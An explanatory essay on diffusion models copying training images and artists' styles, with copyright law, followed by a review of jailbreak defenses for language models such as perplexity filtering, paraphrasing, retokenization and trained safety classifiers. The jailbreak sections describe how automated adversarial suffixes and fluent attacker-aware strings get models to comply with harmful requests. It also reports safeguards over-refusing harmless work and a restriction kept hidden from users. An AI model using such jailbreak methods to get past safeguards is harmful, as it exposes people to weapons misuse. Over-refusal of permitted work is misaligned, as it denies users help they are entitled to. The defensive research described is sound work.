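Greg Rutkowski, a game artist whose name was popular in prompts, and Ruan Jia had low scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1, though version 1.4 had captured their styles. Somepalli and colleagues suggest that the developers either removed some artists' work from the training data or made the model unlearn it. They suspect this happened to the work of Ruan Jia, Wadim Kashin, Anton Fadeev, Justin Gerard and Amano. For Rutkowski, they cite a news report they found after finishing the study.

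When Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out, Fortune (2022) reported that users could no longer generate images in Rutkowski's style. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, denied that it had removed artists' work or restricted prompts that named them. He attributed the change to a new text encoder. Earlier versions used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data included many artists and celebrities, while version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on data that included far fewer.

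Version 2.1 is version 2.0 with further training, so the same explanation could apply to it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) mentions the new encoder and a filter for adult content, but not the removal of any artists. Microsoft's copy of the model card also lists the encoder and the filter. The filter might have accidentally removed some artists' work, since Stability AI admits that in version 2.0 the filter cut out many harmless pictures of people.

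A low score therefore shows that an artist's name no longer produces their style, but not why. Mostaque was not a neutral source, because users were accusing the company of censorship, but versions 1.4 and 2.1 differ in both their encoders and their training data, so comparing their scores cannot show that the company removed any artists. Counting each artist's pictures in the filtered training data would help, but Somepalli's team does not report such a count.

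### What copyright protects

Copyright protects the creative expression in a particular work, and artists are generally free to imitate one another's styles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that the same freedom should apply to image generators. EFF also points out that a model can learn an artist's style partly from other people's imitations, when the captions name that artist. A high CSD score is therefore not evidence of infringement, and it doesn't prove that the model trained on the artist's own pictures.

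Style could still matter indirectly. US courts deciding whether an unlicensed use is "fair use" consider, among other things, its effect on the market for the original work. Understanding AI's *Copyright lawsuits pose a serious threat to generative AI*, a 2023 newsletter article, argues that a generator that can imitate a living artist is likely to reduce demand for that artist's work. A judge might count this against the developer, and CSD scores could help show how good the imitation is.

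Copied content is more likely to infringe, but Somepalli's definition of copying differs from the legal test. US courts ask whether the new work is substantially similar to an earlier work's protected expression. Understanding AI notes that even a wholly original picture of Mickey Mouse may infringe Disney's copyright. Such a picture might not count as a copy under Somepalli's definition, because it need not contain an object identical to one in a training image. Conversely, a generated image that reuses a plain background from a photograph could count as a copy but take too little creative expression to infringe.

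Somepalli has mostly avoided taking a side on the law. In the 2022 study, which Somepalli reprinted in the dissertation, the team wrote that some copying may be acceptable or fair use and some may be "stealing", and left readers to draw their own conclusions. The impact statement in the team's 2023 paper is more critical, describing text-to-image models as "prone to violating intellectual property rights and causing harm to artists", even without users' knowledge. In the dissertation's introduction, Somepalli writes that generative models blur the line between inspiration and infringement and create a "legal gray area". Somepalli has also spoken at GenLaw, a workshop on generative AI and law.

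### Does a model contain copies of its training images?

In January 2023, three artists filed a class action, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, describing Stable Diffusion as a "complex collage tool" containing "compressed copies" of its training images. If the model contains copies, Stability AI could be liable for distributing it, whatever users do with it. The copying research supports the artists' claim for some images, because a model can't reproduce a picture almost exactly unless it has retained a lot of information about it.

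The opposing argument is that such copies are rare and that the model is too small to contain many. Eric Wallace, a co-author of Carlini's study, told Understanding AI that the lawsuit was "stretching the truth a lot". EFF calculates that Stable Diffusion takes up four gigabytes and learned from over five billion images, which leaves less than one byte for each. (With the 2 billion or so images in its main training set, the figure would be about two bytes.)

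This calculation shows that the model cannot contain copies of all its training images, but it could contain some. If a recognizable picture took 10,000 bytes, four gigabytes could hold 400,000 of them, or one in 12,500 of the five billion training images EFF cites. EFF accepts that a model can occasionally reproduce a training image, and says that the strongest lawsuit would come from the owner of such an image.

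EFF also understates how often copying happens. It puts the chance of reproducing a training image at less than one in a million, even with a prompt designed to do so. This figure seems to come from dividing the roughly 100 pictures that Carlini's group recovered by the 175 million images they generated. But that counts each picture only once. The model generated at least 10 nearly identical copies of each of the 94 pictures found automatically, which makes at least 940 copies, or more than five in a million. The average is also misleading, because the chance was at least 2% for those pictures' captions and close to zero for most others.

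The education company DeepLearning.AI describes the 2022 study and names Somepalli in a summary on its site, *Image Generators Copy Training Data*. The publication Understanding AI reports the study's copying rate without naming the researchers, and warns that many of the matches may be too loose to create legal liability.

Even rare copies could weaken a developer's fair use defense. US courts have allowed companies to copy whole books to build a search engine, partly because the search engine did not show readers the books themselves. The legal scholar Matthew Sag argues that training a generator is usually fair use for a similar reason. But he also told Understanding AI that infringing outputs could "make the whole fair use defense unravel".

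Courts have started to address whether models contain copies, and they have not agreed. In August 2024, the judge in *Andersen* allowed the artists to pursue their claim that Stable Diffusion itself infringes, without deciding whether it does. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because it did not store them. A week later, a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that a language model does contain copies of song lyrics it has memorized. The London and Munich courts applied different laws and had different evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that the model had reproduced from simple prompts, while Getty had dropped its claims about Stable Diffusion's outputs during the trial.

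The US Copyright Office took a middle position in a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. In its view, whether a model's parameters can infringe the copyright in a work depends on whether the model has memorized substantial protected expression from that work. Under this approach, an overall copying rate such as Somepalli's would not decide a case. An artist would need evidence about their own pictures, and a search for close matches could help provide it.

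## Testing simple defenses against jailbreaks of language models

Language models can also produce text their developers want to prevent, such as instructions for making weapons. Developers train aligned models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around this training. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that a program could find jailbreaks. It searched for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made a model comply. The strings usually looked like gibberish, and those found using open models often worked on commercial ones.

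In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (September 2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested simple defenses against this attack. Neel Jain led the work. Somepalli was fourth of ten authors, and Somepalli's CV leaves the paper out of its selected publications, so the paper's views are the group's and not specifically Somepalli's. The group adapted methods that researchers had already used to protect image classifiers, to see whether they worked any better for text.

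### Limiting the attacker's budget

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do and what they know. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense but can change a picture only slightly, so that it still looks normal to a person. Jain's group thought both assumptions fit language models poorly.

Computation is a more realistic limit on attackers than the size of the change to a prompt, because no one checks prompts by eye before they reach the model. Zou's attack needed 513,000 model evaluations, and Jain's group estimated that such attacks take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. They therefore allowed the attacker the same 513,000 evaluations and set no limit on the length of the attack string. Under this threat model, a defense is useful if it makes attacks require much more computation,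 even if it can't stop all of them.

The group also proposed assuming that parts of the system are secret, such as the model's weights and any filters around it. Companies like OpenAI keep these secret. An attacker who had the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing and would not need a jailbreak. The group points out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID also get much of their security from secret parameters.

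An obvious objection to relying on secrecy is that secrets leak and attackers can often practice on a similar system. The paper cites work in which attackers beat detectors of doctored images without knowing the detectors' weights. Zou's strings, developed on open models, also worked on closed ones. Jain's group tested some attackers who knew the defense, but left open whether attacks that get past a copy of a defense would also get past the secret original.

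### Filtering out gibberish

The first defense flags prompts with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds unlikely. A prompt of n tokens passes the filter if

−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) < T

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it, and T is a threshold. The left side is the logarithm of the perplexity. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10, it comes to 2.3, and if every token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it comes to 9.2.

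An attacker could hide a short string of unlikely tokens in a long, ordinary prompt. Ten such tokens among 90 likely ones would raise the average score only to 3.0. The group therefore also tried a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into 10-token chunks and flags the prompt if any chunk scores too high. A chunk made up of the ten unlikely tokens would still score 9.2.

The group set T to the highest score of any prompt in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests without attack strings. For the windowed filter, they used the highest score of any chunk of those prompts. Every request in AdvBench therefore passes, and the model has to refuse it without help, because the filters are meant to detect only attack strings.

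Across five models of about 7 billion parameters, at most 1% of attacks got past the whole-prompt perplexity filter, and none got past the windowed one. But the whole-prompt filter also flagged about 6% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set, and the windowed filter flagged about 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% when ChatGLM computed the perplexity to 16% when Guanaco did.

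The group then simulated an attacker who knew about the filter and searched for strings that were both effective and fluent. This mostly failed. When the search weighted fluency heavily enough for most strings to pass the whole-prompt filter, only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack worked little better than a plain request. The best variant had a success rate of 52% and a 32% chance of passing the windowed filter. If those chances were independent, about one attempt in six would do both, so the paper's claim that the defense succeeds even against an informed attacker is slightly overstated.

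### Rewriting the prompt

Two other defenses alter the prompt to try to disrupt the adversarial string. In one, paraphrasing, a second model rewrites the prompt before it reaches the main model. The group used ChatGPT, whose rewrites usually kept the request and dropped the gibberish.

Retokenization changes less, leaving the text the same but splitting it into more, smaller tokens. A language model reads text as tokens, which its tokenizer builds by merging smaller pieces, and the attack string may depend on a particular sequence of tokens. The group randomly skipped 40% of the merges, so "studying", for instance, might reach the model as "study" and "ing".

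The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests. The last column is for requests with neither an attack nor a defense.

| Model | Attack, no defense | Attack, paraphrased | Attack, retokenized | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 52% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 52% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | – | 95% |
| Falcon | 70% | – | 78% | 78% |

Paraphrasing mainly restores whatever tendency to refuse the model already had. Vicuna refused most plain requests, so it became safe again once paraphrasing removed the adversarial string. Alpaca complied with 95% of plain requests, and paraphrasing only lowered that to 88%. This small drop came from ChatGPT, which sometimes returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase when the request was harmful.

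Paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary prompts worse, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered the prompt instead of rephrasing it, and Vicuna then replied by thanking the user for the information. The group capped paraphrases at 100 tokens, which would make the defense useless for long documents. An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can also defeat the defense. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser, the group got it to return a 10-token attack string unchanged.

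Retokenization was a weaker defense, and without any attack it raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests from 6% to 11%. The models had apparently learned to refuse requests split into tokens in the usual way, and refused less reliably when the tokens were unfamiliar. The group suggests also using random splits during training, but did not test this. Answer quality fell too, with Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, dropping from 54% to 48%.

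### Training on harmful prompts

The standard defense for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which developers create new attacks at every training step and teach the model to withstand them. An attack on an image can take as little as one step of computation. Finding one of Zou's strings can take hours on several processors, which makes this kind of training impractical for language models.

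Jain's group tried a substitute that needed less computation. They paired harmful prompts that people had written to test a chatbot with refusals, and made these pairs 20% of Alpaca's training data. After 500 more training steps, Alpaca complied with 89% of plain harmful requests, down from 95%. Under attack, the rate fell only from 96% to 95%. When the group also trained the model away from harmful answers, it became unusable, repeating the same word over and over.

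Training on harmful requests written by people gave no protection against strings found by a program. This is weak evidence against adversarial training, because the training included no such strings.

### Why the group favored combinations

Because attacks are rare, a filter that wrongly flags 9% of ordinary prompts is hard to use alone, even if it catches nearly every attack. Suppose that a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. The windowed filter would catch all 1,000, but it would also flag 8.87% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, or about 88,600. A company that refused every flagged prompt would turn away almost 90 harmless prompts for every attack it stopped.

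Jain and colleagues call this untenable and suggest applying another defense to flagged prompts instead of refusing them. If the system paraphrased only the flagged prompts, over 91% of prompts would go through unchanged. A 10% loss of quality on the rest would average out to less than 1% over all prompts, and most of the attacks would still fail on a model like Vicuna. The company could also look for users whose prompts the filter repeatedly flags. The group did not report results for combining the filter with another defense, so the actual performance is unknown.

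### Are simple defenses stronger for text?

The paper's main conjecture is that simple defenses may protect language models better than they protected image classifiers, because programs that search for attack strings are weak. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so a program can work out which small changes help the attack and make them, even while meeting an extra condition such as fooling a detector. With text, the program has to swap whole tokens and test the results, and each extra condition rules out many of the swaps that would have worked.

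The experiments support this claim for 2023. But the group tested essentially one search program, which its inventors had not designed to produce fluent text, so its failure is little evidence about later programs. The group acknowledged this uncertainty, writing that the weakness of text optimizers "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not."

The conjecture also covers only attacks that a program finds. People wrote jailbreaks by hand before Zou's attack, and these are often fluent. A perplexity filter lenient enough to pass every plain harmful request would probably pass most of these jailbreaks too.

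Later adaptive testing gave evidence against the more hopeful interpretation. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, against even the best-defended systems.

### From perplexity to trained classifiers

Some developers now use classifiers, models trained to recognize harmful content, so fluent wording alone does not get an attack through. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its "Constitutional Classifiers" in 2025. It wrote rules on what to allow (such as help with chemistry homework) and what to block (such as help with making chemical weapons), generated examples from the rules, and trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers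 cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computation and works in two stages. A probe checks every exchange by applying a simple formula to numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

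This is much like the combination that Jain's group recommended. Out of a million prompts, the probe would flag about 55,000, nearly as many as the whole-prompt perplexity filter. The second stage would then clear all but about 500, which would be refused. The comparison somewhat favors the newer system, because that system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The improvement over the first generation is also uncertain. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in their comparison of systems, Cunningham and colleagues give the older design a refusal rate of 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. Two intermediate versions had refusal rates under 0.04% but needed far more computing. The saving in computing is clearer, as the final system needs 3.5% as much as the older one.

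Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system. They found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that made the system answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An intermediate version had also survived its official testing, but experts outside that program later broke it with automated tools and considerable effort.

### The cost to users

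Whether the refusal rate is this low depends on how cautious the developer wants to be. When Anthropic released the more capable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards cautiously enough that they would catch some harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can include many queries, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05%. The system passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than refusing them outright.

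Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak reaches only that margin. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government restricted its export because Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding work more often.

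Better training can recover some of the loss. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model after the change, though professional work in fields such as virology still did. For users doing such work, Anthropic has turned to checking who they are. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial security or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards in those fields.

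DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a rough idea of how much safeguards can hurt performance on harmless work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gap.

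Secrecy can make false alarms more harmful, because users can't report the ones they don't know about. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling the affected users. The restriction affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. The company later apologized and made it visible.

Independent evaluators have also started to count false refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones. If the index counted only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

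### The cost to attackers

Several evaluators now measure safeguards by the effort needed to break them, much as Jain's group proposed. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that the effort required had grown. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and over seven hours in another released six months later.

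*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, compares the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

Success rates for single attempts can make safeguards look stronger than they are. The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In these tests, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about an even chance of breaking Astra's safeguards at least once, unless OpenAI noticed and banned them first.

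AISI found it much easier to jailbreak models on topics other than biological misuse, and found that more capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest to protect because users can switch off the classifiers and cheaply train the models to stop refusing.
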